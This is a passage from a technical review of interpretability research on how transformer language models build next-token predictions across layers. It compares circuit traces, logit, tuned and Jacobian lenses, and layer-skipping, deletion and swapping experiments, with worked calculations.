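The change of axis is the most visible difference, and it affects how the curves look. On a linear axis, everything up to 1% of the graph fits into the first hundredth of the plot, so a steep fall there would look like a vertical line at the left edge. The curve would then stay close to zero for the rest of the plot, but the January curve didn't. The choice of axis also doesn't change which words a 30% trace recovers.

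The length of the texts explains little of the difference in trace size. Twenty words are about 25 tokens, and 40 words are about 50. For a model with 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer, the shorter texts give a graph of about 326,000 edges and the longer ones about 1.27 million. Thirty percent of the smaller graph is about 98,000 edges, and 0.1% of the larger one is about 1,300. The January traces therefore contained many more edges, as well as a larger share of the graph, even though their texts were shorter.

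The choice of models can't explain the difference either, since OLMo 2 7B appears in both studies. Averaging might have contributed, because a threshold gives a different trace size for each text, and the average of many steep curves that fall at different points can look like a gentle slope. However, the January paper also shows curves for single texts, including one where a close match required almost the full model.

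The two selection rules pick the same edges if the scores are the same. Suppose the January rule keeps the 2,000 edges it can reach through edges that score at least 0.01. The May search always adds the highest-scoring edge available. As long as any of the 2,000 are missing from its trace, at least one of them is available, so the search adds one of them before any edge that scores below 0.01. When its trace has 2,000 edges, they are the same ones the January rule keeps.

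Raw norm is a poor score for choosing edges because the residual stream tends to grow as layers add to it, so vectors in late layers can be much larger than vectors in early ones. Suppose the stream has a norm of 50 after the first layer and 1,000 near the top, and that many attention edges in late layers have norms of 60. A search by raw norm will take all of these attention edges it can reach before it takes the residual edge at the bottom, which has a norm of 50. Until it takes that edge, the trace isn't connected to the words of the text. Each late attention edge also adds a node at another position, with thousands more edges to consider, so the trace could include a large part of the graph before it became useful.

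Dividing by the total at each node avoids this. The residual edge at the bottom might score 0.6, while an attention edge with a norm of 60 scores less than 0.06 if it enters a node alongside a stream with a norm of 1,000. The search therefore reaches the embedding early.

This would explain the reversal well, but the January experiment may not have used raw norms. Its thresholds run from 0.0000001 to 1, the natural range for scores that sum to 1 at each node. The trace of 30% in OLMo 2 7B came from a threshold of 0.001. This model's vectors have 4,096 entries, so a raw norm below 0.001 would mean that the entries average less than 0.00000025 in size, and it seems unlikely that most edges are so small. A threshold of 0.001 makes more sense for normalised scores. At the 25th token, 801 edges enter each attention node, so their average normalised score is about 0.00125, and the threshold would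 keep some of these edges and drop others.

If the scores were in fact normalised, the two methods would choose nearly the same edges, and something else would have to be the explanation, possibly the code. In January the researchers removed edges with hooks, which are small functions that intercept a model's internal values during a run. In May they modified the models' source code. A mistake in either version could change the results a great deal. For instance, if some of the excluded edges stayed active in the May runs, small traces would look better than they are.

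Neither paper offers an explanation, and the May paper doesn't cite the January one. The May paper later compares several ways of scoring edges, but doesn't include the raw norm. Both papers say that the results depend on how the trace is identified, and the January paper adds that a better method might lower the density. The obvious experiment is to compute both scores with the same code, on OLMo 2 7B and the same texts.

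Until someone does this, the May result is more informative than the January one about whether a small subgraph can be enough. If the May masked runs are correct, the small traces work. The January traces show only that one selection of edges failed, which is not enough to support the conclusion of "dense computation".

The same reasoning applies to the slow part of the May curve. Well above 1% of the graph, adding the edges that s-Trace chooses improves the trace slowly, but another method might recover most of the distribution from far fewer edges. The January paper's results make this a serious possibility. Its traces passed two of the same checks, since they beat random subgraphs of equal size and removing them damaged the prediction more than removing random edges did, yet by the May figures they were hundreds of times larger than necessary.

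### Does the curve have phases?

In physics, a phase transition is a change in the state of a system, as when water freezes. "Phase" can also mean a period of time or a section of a curve. The May paper separates its two phases with a formula, so we can check which meaning fits.

The construction phase is the range where the curve's slope is more than 20% of its maximum, and everything above that range is the refinement phase. Averaged over the models, the construction phase runs from 0.0215% to 1.67% of the edges, which the researchers round to 0.01% and 1%.

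To see what the rule can detect, we can apply it to a made-up curve that has no phases:

error = 1 / (1 + *s*/0.001)

where *s* is the size of the trace as a fraction of the graph. The same simple formula holds at every size:

| Trace size | Error |
| --- | --- |
| 0.001% | 0.99 |
| 0.01% | 0.91 |
| 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.09 |
| 10% | 0.01 |

Write *u* for *s*/0.001. The slope of this curve against the natural logarithm of *s* is −*u*/(1 + *u*)². It is steepest at *u* = 1, where its size is 0.25, so the cut-off is 0.05. Setting *u*/(1 + *u*)² equal to 0.05 gives

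*u*² − 18*u* + 1 = 0

with solutions of about 0.056 and 17.9. The rule therefore finds a "construction phase" from 0.000056 to 0.018, or 0.0056% to 1.8% of the graph, although nothing special happens at either point.

The range is wider than the reported one, so the real curves fall more steeply in the middle. The slightly adjusted curve 1 / (1 + (*s*/0.0019)^1.33) is just as smooth, and applying the rule to it gives boundaries at 0.000217 and 0.0167, almost exactly where the researchers found them.

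The rule finds a construction phase even when the error falls in a straight line. If the error is 1 − *s*, as it roughly was in January, its slope against the logarithm of *s* is −*s*. The curve is then steepest at the full graph, so the construction phase runs from 20% of the edges to 100%. Any curve that starts near 1 and ends at 0 has a steepest part, and the rule will put boundaries around it. The boundaries are useful for comparing models, but they can't show that a model does one kind of computation below 1% and another kind above it.

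These calculations take the slope against the logarithm of *s*. The printed formulas for the slope and for computation density (the area under the error curve) use *s* itself, while the text or the plots use its logarithm. The choice makes a large difference. If the slope is taken against *s*, the construction phase of the first made-up curve starts at zero and ends at 0.12% of the graph. The area under the whole curve is about 0.007 on a linear axis, but 0.40 on a logarithmic axis from 0.001% to 100%, scaled to a width of 1. Density scores from the two papers are therefore comparable only if they use the same axis.

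Neither of the two measurements that the researchers report shows a real change at 1% of the graph, though other measurements could. The share of probability that a trace recovers grows with the logarithm of its size from the top 10% onwards, with no break at the 1% boundary. The mix of layers does change, but the share of early layers peaks at about 0.1% of the graph, in the middle of the construction phase, and declines from there.

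The average curve can't rule out sudden changes either. If the error for each text dropped all at once at some subgraph size, and that size varied from 0.01% to 1% across texts, the average over thousands of texts would still be smooth. Curves for individual texts, measured at closely spaced sizes, would be a better test.

The May curve can be described as strongly diminishing returns, without the word "phase". For a typical passage, the first thousandth of the edges recovers the most likely token, and the first hundredth recovers about half of the probability mass. To get from half to 90%, s-Trace has to add several times as many edges as it has already used.

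## What intermediate layers predict when they are decoded

Researchers use tools called lenses to check whether the residual stream already contains a rough prediction partway through the model, which traces can't show. A lens converts the vector at an intermediate layer into probabilities. The two most common lenses give very different results for the first few layers, so the case for an early guess depends a good deal on which one you trust.

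### The logit lens

The logit lens simply skips the remaining layers. It takes the vector at one position after layer *l*, applies the model's own final normalisation and multiplies the result by the output matrix *W*:

logits = *W* · norm(*h*ₗ)

The logit lens needs no training. The final vector is a sum of terms added layer by layer, and the logit lens keeps only the terms up to layer *l*. Its output is what those terms contribute to the final logits, except that the normalisation uses a different divisor.

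The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposed the method in 2020 and tried it on GPT-2. Belrose and colleagues recount that the decoded distributions moved more or less steadily towards the final one from layer to layer. A year later, however, nostalgebraist found that the lens extracted little from GPT-Neo, an open family of models, and that keeping the model's last layer as part of the lens helped only partly. Belrose and colleagues had similar trouble with BLOOM and a small OPT model. In more than half of the layers, the top prediction was often the most recent input token, which is rarely a plausible next word.

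The readings can also be biased where they look sensible. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's distributions for GPT-Neo-2.7B over many texts and compared them with the model's own average. At most layers the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two was 4 to 5 bits. The divergence would be 4 bits if the lens gave every token that the model uses a sixteenth of the average probability the model gives it. By the same measure, the outputs of the Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters are only 0.0068 bits apart.

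Because of this bias, we can't read the sequence of guesses as a forecast that improves as evidence comes in. A good forecaster's estimates shouldn't move in a predictable direction, but with the logit lens, we can predict that certain tokens will gain probability in later layers regardless of the input text.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues identify two causes. First, the contributions of later layers don't average out to zero, so dropping them also removes a constant that the model may rely on. Second, different layers can represent the same information differently. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, for example, the fourth layer introduces two dimensions with such large variance that they dominate all the others. The tuned lens corrects for the first problem with an offset *b* and for the second with a matrix *A*:

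logits = *W* · norm(*A*ₗ*h*ₗ + *b*ₗ)

Every layer gets its own *A* and *b*, while the model stays as it was. Training adjusts them to minimise the average of

KL(*P*, *Q*) = Σ *P*(*v*) log(*P*(*v*) / *Q*(*v*))

where *P* is the model's final distribution and *Q* is the lens's. The matrix starts out as the identity, so training begins from the logit lens. It takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or 66 million tokens in all.

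The lens is trained to match the model's output rather than the actual next word in the text. Belrose and colleagues chose this target so that training wouldn't reward the lens for learning anything the model hasn't learned. But training still rewards the lens for learning things that the model computes only after layer *l*.

"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" tested the method on several families of models with up to 20 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Pythia, OPT and BLOOM. The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and lower perplexity throughout, a measure of how poorly a lens predicts the actual text. The tuned lens's perplexity also tended to fall with each layer, which is the main evidence for gradual refinement. On a sample text in GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens produced nothing intelligible before layer 21, while the tuned lens produced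 plausible words much earlier.

A trained lens could rely on patterns that the model doesn't use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that information one can decode from a layer need not play any part in the model's prediction. Belrose and colleagues had already tested for this problem. They found the directions in the residual stream that most influenced the lens's output and removed them during a normal run. This tended to change the model's output disproportionately too, so the lens and the model use many of the same features. The test covers only features that vary from text to text, so it doesn't cover the offset *b*, which is the same for every text.

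*Darkness Visible* (2026) compares the two lenses on a model with 12 layers. Its figures give the share of about 205,000 tokens for which the lens's top guess was the correct next token:

| Decoded after | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Layer 1 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Layer 3 | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| Layer 6 | 8.6% | 16.2% |
| Layer 9 | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| Layer 11 | 34.4% | 37.3% |
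| Layer 12 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

Halfway through the model, the tuned lens is right less than half as often as the final output. With both lenses, most of the improvement comes in the second half. Individual cases vary widely. After "Abraham", the model's top prediction is "Lincoln" from the first layer, but in a sentence about the speed of light, "second" becomes the top prediction only at the last layer.

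The paper also records the layer at which the tuned lens first ranks the correct token highest. This happens at some layer for 46.9% of tokens, but the final output is correct for only 39.0%. So for about 8% of tokens, a layer ranked the correct token highest and a later layer replaced it. Some of these will have been lucky guesses of common words, but later layers clearly introduce some mistakes as well as correcting others.

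### Common words in the first layers

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) examined what the low-accuracy early guesses were in GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They cut off English Wikipedia paragraphs at random points, had each model predict the next token, and used tuned lenses published by Belrose's group to record the top token at every layer. They then sorted these tokens by how common they are in Wikipedia, where the ten most common tokens make up 23 to 25% of the text.

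In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the top guesses after the first layer, but only about a third of the final predictions. The share of tokens outside the thousand most common rose from about 10% of the early guesses to roughly 40% of the final predictions. The other three models followed the same pattern.

Later layers change most of these early guesses. In both Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, the final prediction differs from the first-layer guess about 80% of the time when that guess is one of the ten most common tokens, and almost every time when it is outside the hundred most common.

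Gupta and colleagues call this "Guess-then-Refine". In their explanation, the vector has gathered little context by the first layer and has not yet passed through the middle MLPs, where earlier research located much of a model's factual knowledge. Guessing common words is the best strategy without this information, and they think models learn it naturally in pre-training. The blog post that introduced the logit lens had already suggested a similar idea, but gave no measurements.

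"Refine" means something different here than in the trace experiments. For Kervadec and colleagues, it means filling in the probabilities of the other tokens after a trace has recovered the most likely one, whereas for Gupta and colleagues it mostly means replacing the most likely token. If the first layers had settled the most likely token and later ones only adjusted the rest, the tuned lens should show few reversals, but it shows 80%.

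### Does the guess belong to the model or to the lens?

The logit lens doesn't show these common words. When Gupta and colleagues applied it to the same models, most of the top guesses in early layers were tokens outside the thousand most common. They say this is because the lens cannot decode early layers. About 98% of the tokens in a 50,000-token vocabulary are outside the thousand most common, so even a random ranking would nearly always put one of them first.

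This is a reasonable explanation, but the logit lens directly measures how much the early vector itself adds to the final logits. By that measure, the first layers do little to favour common words. The later layers must supply that preference, possibly in response to the early layers' output. The tuned lens replaces the later layers with a matrix and an offset meant to approximate what those layers add on average. Some of the common words in the "early" guesses could therefore come from the later layers, through the lens's training.

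To see how far this could go, suppose that the vector after the first layer contained no information about the text at all. The lens would have to give the same distribution *Q* every time. The part of its average loss that depends on *Q* is

−Σ *P̄*(*v*) log *Q*(*v*)

where *P̄* is the average of the model's final distributions, and this is smallest when *Q* equals *P̄*. So a lens trained on a useless vector will learn the average frequencies of the model's predictions.

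A lens with no information about the text gives the model's average prediction, so its top guess will be a common word even if the model itself rarely predicts one. Suppose that in each of 20 texts, the model gives a probability of 0.8 to a noun that fits only that text, and 0.2 to "the". Averaged over the texts, "the" still has 0.2, but each noun has only 0.04. The lens therefore ranks "the" first for all 20 texts, and the model's final output overturns that guess every time, even though the early layers held no prediction to revise.

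The real first-layer vectors must contain some information about the next word, because when they are decoded to one of the ten most common tokens, that guess matches the model's final prediction about 20% of the time. If the lens always gave the same word, it would match only as often as the model predicts that word. The ten tokens together make up about a third of Pythia's final predictions, or 3.3% each on average, and a single one is unlikely to account for as much as 20%. Much of the information may come from the current token, since "the" is a good guess after "of". The accuracy figures for the 12-layer model are consistent with this. Decoding the embedding gives 3.5% accuracy, about what one would get by always guessing "the", which makes up 4 to 5% of Wikipedia. Decoding after one layer gives 9.0%.

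Gupta and colleagues tested in two ways whether the lens might be responsible. They first compared each token's average probability under the tuned lens with its average in the final output, and found a close match even in early layers. The logit lens gave common tokens far too little probability. The tuned lens's close match rules out the possibility that it inflates common words on average. It doesn't rule out the case just described, because in the example with 20 texts the averages match exactly, at 0.2 for "the" and 0.04 for each noun.

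Training also makes a close match likely. If we ignore normalisation, the gradient of the average loss with respect to the offset *b* is

*W*ᵀ(*Q̄* − *P̄*)

where *Q̄* is the lens's average distribution. Training moves this towards zero, and so tends to bring the two averages together, however much or little the vector contains.

For the second control, Gupta and colleagues retrained the lens after reducing the influence of "the" on the loss by a factor of 1,000. This made "the" count about as much as a word ranked between 101st and 1,000th in frequency. In Pythia-6.9B, "the" was still the second most frequent top guess in the early layers, so the lens's frequent training on the word isn't the only reason it appears there.

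Whether the control shows more than that depends on how they reduced the weight of "the", which their description leaves unclear. They may have shrunk the term for "the" in the sum over the vocabulary. But then the best possible lens would give "the" a tiny fraction of its proper probability at every layer, and the word should have disappeared from the top even if the model did predict it. They seem more likely to have skipped most of the positions where "the" was the next token. The model still gives "the" some probability at the remaining positions. If that probability averaged 2%, few other tokens would have a higher average, and a lens trained on a useless vector would still rank "the" near the top. The other nine common tokens kept their full weight in either case.

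They also argue that a bias from the training objective should appear at every layer, since every layer's lens is trained on the same objective, whereas common words dominate the predictions only at early layers. This is evidence against a constant bias, but a lens that predicts words by their average frequency when the vector contains little information would produce the same pattern, because later vectors contain more information.

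Everyone can accept that the first layers contain little usable information about the next word, so common words are the best guess there. The open question is whether the model or the lens produces that guess. Pre-training scores only the final output, so it does not directly reward a good guess after the first layer, but training a tuned lens for that layer does. I would therefore not describe the common words as the model's own early prediction without further evidence.

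One could get that evidence by giving each layer's lens the average vector for that layer instead of a particular text's vector. If the top guess is the same common word that the lens usually gives, that guess depends little on the text. Swapping in vectors from unrelated texts would show how much of the remaining variation depends on context. Neither test requires new training.

### Newer lenses and other models

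A more recent method avoids training the lens to match the output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, introduces the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each entry of one vector changes when one slightly changes each entry of another. The researchers compute it between the vector at layer *l* and the final vectors at the same and later positions, and average it over positions and 1,000 texts. They then decode with

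logits = *W* · norm(*J*ₗ*h*ₗ)

The Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens when *J* is the identity matrix. It measures how a change at layer *l* would affect the output, whereas the tuned lens learns which outputs tend to accompany a given vector.

In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. They decoded the vectors partway through the word "crookedly". The top words were "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". The lens showed "edly", the token the model was about to write, only in the last few layers. On prompts that require unspoken intermediate steps, they found that the tuned lens tended to "skip ahead" to the output.

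The middle layers in this example contain words that neither appear in the text nor come next. A tuned lens might still find "edly" in the same vectors, because a vector can contain both. But the lens is trained to predict the next token, so it outputs a prediction whether or not the layer is mainly computing one. A smooth series of next-token predictions from the tuned lens is therefore weak evidence that the layers refine such a prediction.

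The Jacobian lens averages over later positions, so it favours words that the model might write at some point, although the researchers report similar results from a version restricted to the current position. It is also an approximation, because it treats the remaining layers as a single linear map. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) studies why the averaged matrix comes close to the best possible readout, and how nonlinearity and non-Gaussian data distort it.

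For roughly the first third of the model, the Jacobian lens gives mostly noise. This is relevant to the early predictions of common words because neither the Jacobian lens nor the logit lens has a learned offset, and neither shows a clear early prediction of words like "the". The comparison is loose, since these results come from Claude models and Gupta and colleagues studied older open ones. Running all three lenses on Pythia-6.9B would be more informative.

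Work on other kinds of models mostly uses the logit lens and places the final prediction late. *LayerLens* (Rathi, 2026), a master's project, applies the lens to GPT-2 and to Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 28 layers. Rathi considers the readings from the first nine layers of the Qwen model too unreliable to include in the statistics. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) decodes two models that take speech as input and measures how often the final top token is among the three best guesses at each layer. In Qwen2.5-Omni this share reaches 40% in the middle layers and rises steadily towards 100% from layer 21. In Kimi-Audio it is zero until layer 19 and then climbs steeply. A reading of zero could mean that the prediction isn't there yet or that the lens can't detect it, and we can't determine which from the logit lens alone.

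The tuned lens isn't always an improvement either. *LatentLens* (2026) tests it on the positions where a language model processes an image, and counts how many of the decoded words are interpretable. The tuned lens beat the logit lens by 1.8 percentage points for one of four combinations of language model and image encoder, and did worse for the other three. The two lenses can also give similar results, as *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found on yes-or-no questions, although this was an exploratory check with a single training run and 100 prompts. Comparing two fixed answers may be less sensitive to the choice of lens than finding the top token in a vocabulary of 50,000, where a small bias can change which token ranks first.

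### How lens readings compare with traces

The logit lens is a special case of a trace. In a model with 32 layers, for example, applying the logit lens at layer 8 is the same as running a trace that keeps every edge up to layer 8 and, above that, only the residual edges at the last position. The trace sets all other edges to zero, so the masked run carries the vector from layer 8 to the output unchanged.

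This lets us compare the two methods by size. For a model with 32 attention heads per layer and a text of 100 tokens, the numbers of edges that can affect the reading are:

| Subgraph | Edges | Share of the graph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logit lens after layer 1 | 3,265 | 0.07% |
| Minimal core | 5,022 | 0.1% |
| Logit lens after layer 2 | 165,163 | 3.3% |
| Logit lens after layer 8 | 1,136,551 | 22.6% |
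| Logit lens after layer 16 | 2,431,735 | 48.4% |

At layer 8, a quarter of the way through these models, the logit lens has more than 200 times as many edges as the minimal core. If the lens does as badly there as it does elsewhere, it will still usually miss the final top token, which the core typically recovers. The core has far fewer early edges than the lens but also has some late ones, which must be important for recovering that token.

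Later layers can bring information to the last position. For example, a model might complete "Marie Curie was born in" with "Warsaw". Suppose that early MLPs at the position of "Curie" retrieve facts about her, and that an attention head in layer 20 moves her birthplace to the position of "in". A trace could then predict "Warsaw" using mostly early edges around "Curie", plus the one edge in layer 20 and the residual edges from there to the output. Decoding the last position after layer 10 would reveal nothing about Warsaw, because no attention head has moved that information there yet. A tuned lens might well give "the" instead.

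A model's minimal core can therefore lie mostly in early layers even though the predictions decoded from those layers are mostly wrong. Early layers can do most of the computation that a prediction needs without producing the prediction at the last position.

The lens evidence counts against a stronger reading of the trace result. Kervadec and colleagues suggest that later layers might add nuance to "the predictions established earlier". This fits the lens evidence if "earlier" refers to smaller traces, but not if it refers to earlier layers, because most of the top tokens that the tuned lens finds in the first layers have been replaced by the final layer.

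Success with a lens wouldn't establish the trace result either. Suppose a tuned lens recovered the final top token halfway through the model on most texts. This would show that the second half isn't needed for that token, provided one adds the lens's learned matrix and offset. For vectors with 4,096 entries, the matrix alone has about 17 million trained numbers that aren't part of the model. The lens's success also wouldn't show whether the prediction depends on a few thousand of the edges in the first half or on nearly all of them.

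Word frequency seems to connect the two lines of work. Kervadec and colleagues find that texts whose most likely next token is a common one tend to need fewer edges, with correlations between −0.22 and −0.45 across models. They take this as a sign that small traces encode how common words are, which resembles the early guesses that Gupta and colleagues describe. But the correlation concerns which texts are easy to reconstruct, and doesn't show what a trace predicts when it is too small to recover the right token. Such a trace might produce "the", or it might produce a rare token, as the logit lens does in early layers. Kervadec and colleagues have already collected failed traces, and counting the top tokens of those traces would settle this.

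One could also apply a lens inside a trace, because the masked run of a minimal core has a residual stream at every layer, just like a normal run. If decoding the stream at the last position gave the final top token in the first third of the layers, the core would contain an early prediction in the full sense. If the token appeared only after a late attention edge had brought it in, the late layers would have made the prediction from material the early layers supplied.

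## What happens when layers are skipped or removed

A lens shows what the residual stream contains after a given layer, but not how much the final output depends on that layer. Researchers measure this dependence by skipping the layer and running the rest of the model as usual. If early layers determine the most likely token and later ones only adjust the other probabilities, skipping a late layer should rarely change the top token.

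Csordás and colleagues ran the most detailed experiments of this kind, mainly on Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They used 10 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, because earlier work had found that disturbing layers reduces performance more on maths than on other tasks. They repeated the main measurements on two other sizes of Llama 3.1 and three Qwen 3 models.

### How much each layer adds

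Their simplest measurement compares the length of the vector a layer adds with the length of the residual stream it adds to. If *h* is the stream that enters the layer, *a* the combined output of its attention heads and *m* its MLP output, the relative contribution is

‖*a* + *m*‖ / ‖*h*‖

This ratio should fall with depth even in an untrained model. Normalising the input makes all layers write vectors of similar length, while the stream grows as those vectors accumulate. If every layer added a vector of length 1 in a random direction, the stream would have a length of about √*l* after *l* layers, and the relative contribution would be 0.32 at layer 10, 0.16 at layer 40 and 0.11 at layer 80. Training could offset this by giving late layers larger weights, but weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, discourages that. *Void in Language Models* (2025) summarises a related explanation,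 the "Curse of Depth", in which this way of normalising makes deep layers pass their input through almost unchanged. Weak late layers could therefore be a side effect of the design instead of a useful division of labour.

In Llama 3.1 70B, however, relative contributions are fairly steady in the first half of the layers, drop sharply near the middle, and grow again only in the last few. The growth of the residual stream alone doesn't explain such a sudden change. The drop is largest for attention, which fits poorly with the idea that attention does more and more of the refining.

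Csordás and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between each layer's contribution and the stream. Suppose the stream is (4, 0). A layer that adds (0, 1) has a cosine of 0 and writes something new. A layer that adds (−1, 0) has a cosine of −1 and partly erases what was there, while one that adds (1, 0) has a cosine of 1 and strengthens it. In Llama 3.1 70B, the cosine starts near zero, is mostly positive for a few layers, and is then mostly negative until the middle of the model. It turns positive there, at about the depth where the relative contributions drop.

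The researchers interpret this as a change from erasing features to strengthening them, but note that a single cosine can hide a mixture of erasing and writing. A layer that adds (−1, 3) writes far more than it erases, yet its cosine is −0.32. Strengthening can also leave the output unchanged. If the last layer added an exact multiple of the stream, the final normalisation would remove it.

### Skipping a layer for the current token and for later ones

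To skip a layer, Csordás and colleagues pass the stream that enters it directly to the next layer. They then measure how much this changes the contribution of each later layer. If *c* is a later layer's contribution in the normal run and *c*′ its contribution in the altered run, the effect is

‖*c* − *c*′‖ / ‖*c*‖

They also measure the change in the output as the length of the difference between the two vectors of probabilities.

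Skipping a layer in the second half of the model has little effect on the layers after it, but changes the output about as much as skipping an earlier layer. The researchers conclude that late layers do important work on the current prediction, mostly independently of one another.

The measure of output change here is the length of the difference between the probability vectors with and without the layer, which is larger when the change is concentrated in a few tokens. If skipping a layer moves 0.2 of the probability from one token to another, the length is 0.28. If the same 0.2 moves from 100 tokens to 100 others, in steps of 0.002, the length is only 0.028, although the total variation distance is 0.2 in both cases. Skipping a late layer that adjusted only many small probabilities would therefore produce little measured change, so the late layers must sometimes change the probabilities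 of the leading tokens considerably.

"Sometimes" is necessary because the researchers report the largest effect over all tokens and problems, not the average, so a layer that matters for a single token can look as important as one that matters for every token. Reporting the largest effect strengthens the result for later layers, because even the largest effect on them was small.

In a second version of the experiment, they skipped a layer at a chosen position in the text and all earlier positions, then measured the effect only on later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half now had almost no effect on later computation, except for a few layers near the top. It also changed later predictions much less than skipping a layer in the first half. Late layers therefore seem to work on the next token without producing results that later positions use. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects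 the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, found the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

Part of this decline comes from the architecture. A layer's output can reach later positions only through attention in higher layers, so the last layer cannot affect later positions, and the second-to-last can affect them only through the last layer's attention. But a layer just above the middle of an 80-layer model still has almost 40 layers above it that can carry its output to later positions.

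These experiments also use fixed text. In normal generation, a late layer that changes one word can affect everything the model writes afterwards.

### Why a trace can be mostly early when late layers matter

Kervadec and colleagues cite the experiment on later tokens as support for their view that late layers mainly refine the prediction of the next token. The experiment also helps explain why the minimal core is mostly in the early layers, even if those layers don't hold a rough prediction.

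If late layers at earlier positions hardly matter, a good trace can leave them out. Suppose a trace of a 32-layer model includes ten earlier positions up to layer 16 and the last position through all 32 layers. Each layer at each position has two residual edges and one MLP edge, so there are 480 edges at the earlier positions and 96 at the last one. Only 48 of these 576 edges, or 8%, are in the upper half of the model, so the trace is mostly in the lower half even if all 32 layers matter equally at the last position.

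The norm measurements are less independent evidence, because s-Trace scores edges by nearly the same ratio that Csordás and colleagues plot. If relative contributions drop halfway through a model, s-Trace will tend to add the later layers' edges last, whether or not the prediction depends on them. The mid-depth drop and the shortage of late edges in the core are therefore partly the same observation.

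Skipping a layer shows how much the output changes without it. In Llama 3.1 70B, the results suggest that relative norms understate the importance of late layers, which add comparatively little to the residual stream but can change the output as much as earlier layers do.

The drop in norms can't be the whole explanation for early cores. Csordás and colleagues found that the norms of late contributions drop less in Qwen 3 than in Llama, especially in the 14-billion-parameter model. Kervadec and colleagues still found a mostly early core in Qwen3-14B, so the number of positions may matter more there than the drop in norms.

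### Where the prediction starts to converge

To see what the second half does, Csordás and colleagues decoded each layer with the logit lens and compared its prediction with the final output. They measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two and the overlap between their five most likely tokens. By both measures, the predictions begin to converge on the final output around the middle, close to where the cosine changes sign and where layers stop affecting later tokens. The researchers take this agreement as evidence that the second half refines the current prediction.

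In Qwen 2.5 the measures agree less well. Hu and colleagues turned each one into a single depth: where the average cosine turns positive, where the divergence falls below half its maximum, and where the overlap first exceeds 0.3. For the instruction-tuned models on GSM8K, these depths are:

| Model | Layers | Cosine turns positive | Divergence halved | Overlap above 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
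| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28 | 75% | 82% | 86% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28 | 75% | 93% | 96% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 48 | 69% | 88% | 96% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 64 | 73% | 92% | 95% |

Some gap is unavoidable, because the divergence has to start falling before it can halve. But an overlap of 0.3 is only one and a half tokens out of five, and three of the four models don't reach it until about 95% of the way through. In the 32-billion-parameter model, about a dozen layers lie between the change in the cosine and the halving of the divergence. Those layers may still be preparing a prediction, or the logit lens may be failing to read one. Either way, these measurements don't show the layers refining a prediction.

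Hu and colleagues admit that their measures are simple and somewhat unstable. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the divergence criterion gives a depth of 7% on GSM8K but 75% and 89% on two other sets of problems.

The largest Qwen 3 model that Csordás and colleagues tested, with 32 billion parameters, is a clearer exception. It uses all its layers, and the early ones matter less than the late ones. Its early layers seem to process each position separately, and the model starts to combine information from earlier positions only at around layer 40 of 64. Before then, the last position could hardly contain a rough prediction based on the whole text.

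### Do deeper models do the same things more slowly?

A deeper model might use its extra layers for new kinds of computation or spread the same computation over more steps. Csordás and colleagues tested which happens by comparing two Qwen 2.5 models, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 28 layers and a 14-billion-parameter model with 48. For every pair of layers, one from each model, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's residual stream from the smaller one's. Training the roughly 1,300 maps took 80 days on a single GPU.

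They measured each map's error relative to the length of the vector it had to predict. Errors were lowest for pairs of layers at the same relative depth, so layer 14 of the small model corresponds best to roughly layer 24 of the large one. They conclude that the larger model is more like a stretched version of the smaller one than one that does entirely new computation.

The larger model reaches the same point as the smaller one after about the same fraction of its layers. This is some evidence against one simple picture of refinement, in which a model needs a fixed number of layers to make a rough prediction and uses the rest to refine it. If that were right, the larger model should reach that point after about the same number of layers as the smaller one.

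However, the evidence comes from a single pair of models from the same family. A low error also shows only that the two streams contain similar information. The large model could compute something new that contributes little to the vector's length, and the error would hardly change.

### Deleting and swapping layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested older and smaller models, four GPT-2 and four Pythia, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They either deleted a single layer or swapped two adjacent layers, so that layer 11, for example, ran before layer 10. They repeated this for every layer, using text from the Pile, a large collection of mixed documents.

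The altered models kept 72 to 95% of their original top-1 accuracy, measured as the share of top predictions that stayed the same. Middle layers were the most robust, and swapping two of them did less harm than deleting one. If layer 11 works almost as well before layer 10 as after it, layer 11 can't depend much on what layer 10 adds.

Belrose and colleagues had found something similar in an earlier test, where deleting any single layer except the first raised perplexity almost imperceptibly. However, the 72 to 95% agreement on top predictions means that deleting one layer changes the most likely token in 5 to 28% of cases, which is a lot if most layers only adjust the probabilities of other tokens.

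Deleting or swapping the first layer, by contrast, ruins every model's predictions, spreading the probability over many tokens. Lad and colleagues suggest that this layer is an extension of the embedding, which converts each token into the form that later layers use. The first layer's importance is therefore not evidence that it contains a rough prediction.

### Four stages

From these results and several other measurements, Lad and colleagues proposed four stages of inference:

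| Stage | What the layers do | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detokenization | Combine nearby tokens into words and names | Attention in early layers concentrates on the preceding tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build up features of meaning | Classifiers can read a word's sense best from middle layers, while the logit lens shows no confident prediction |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into plausible next tokens | Lens predictions become more certain from about the middle |
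| Residual sharpening | Suppress features that are no longer useful | Certainty rises and MLP outputs grow near the end |

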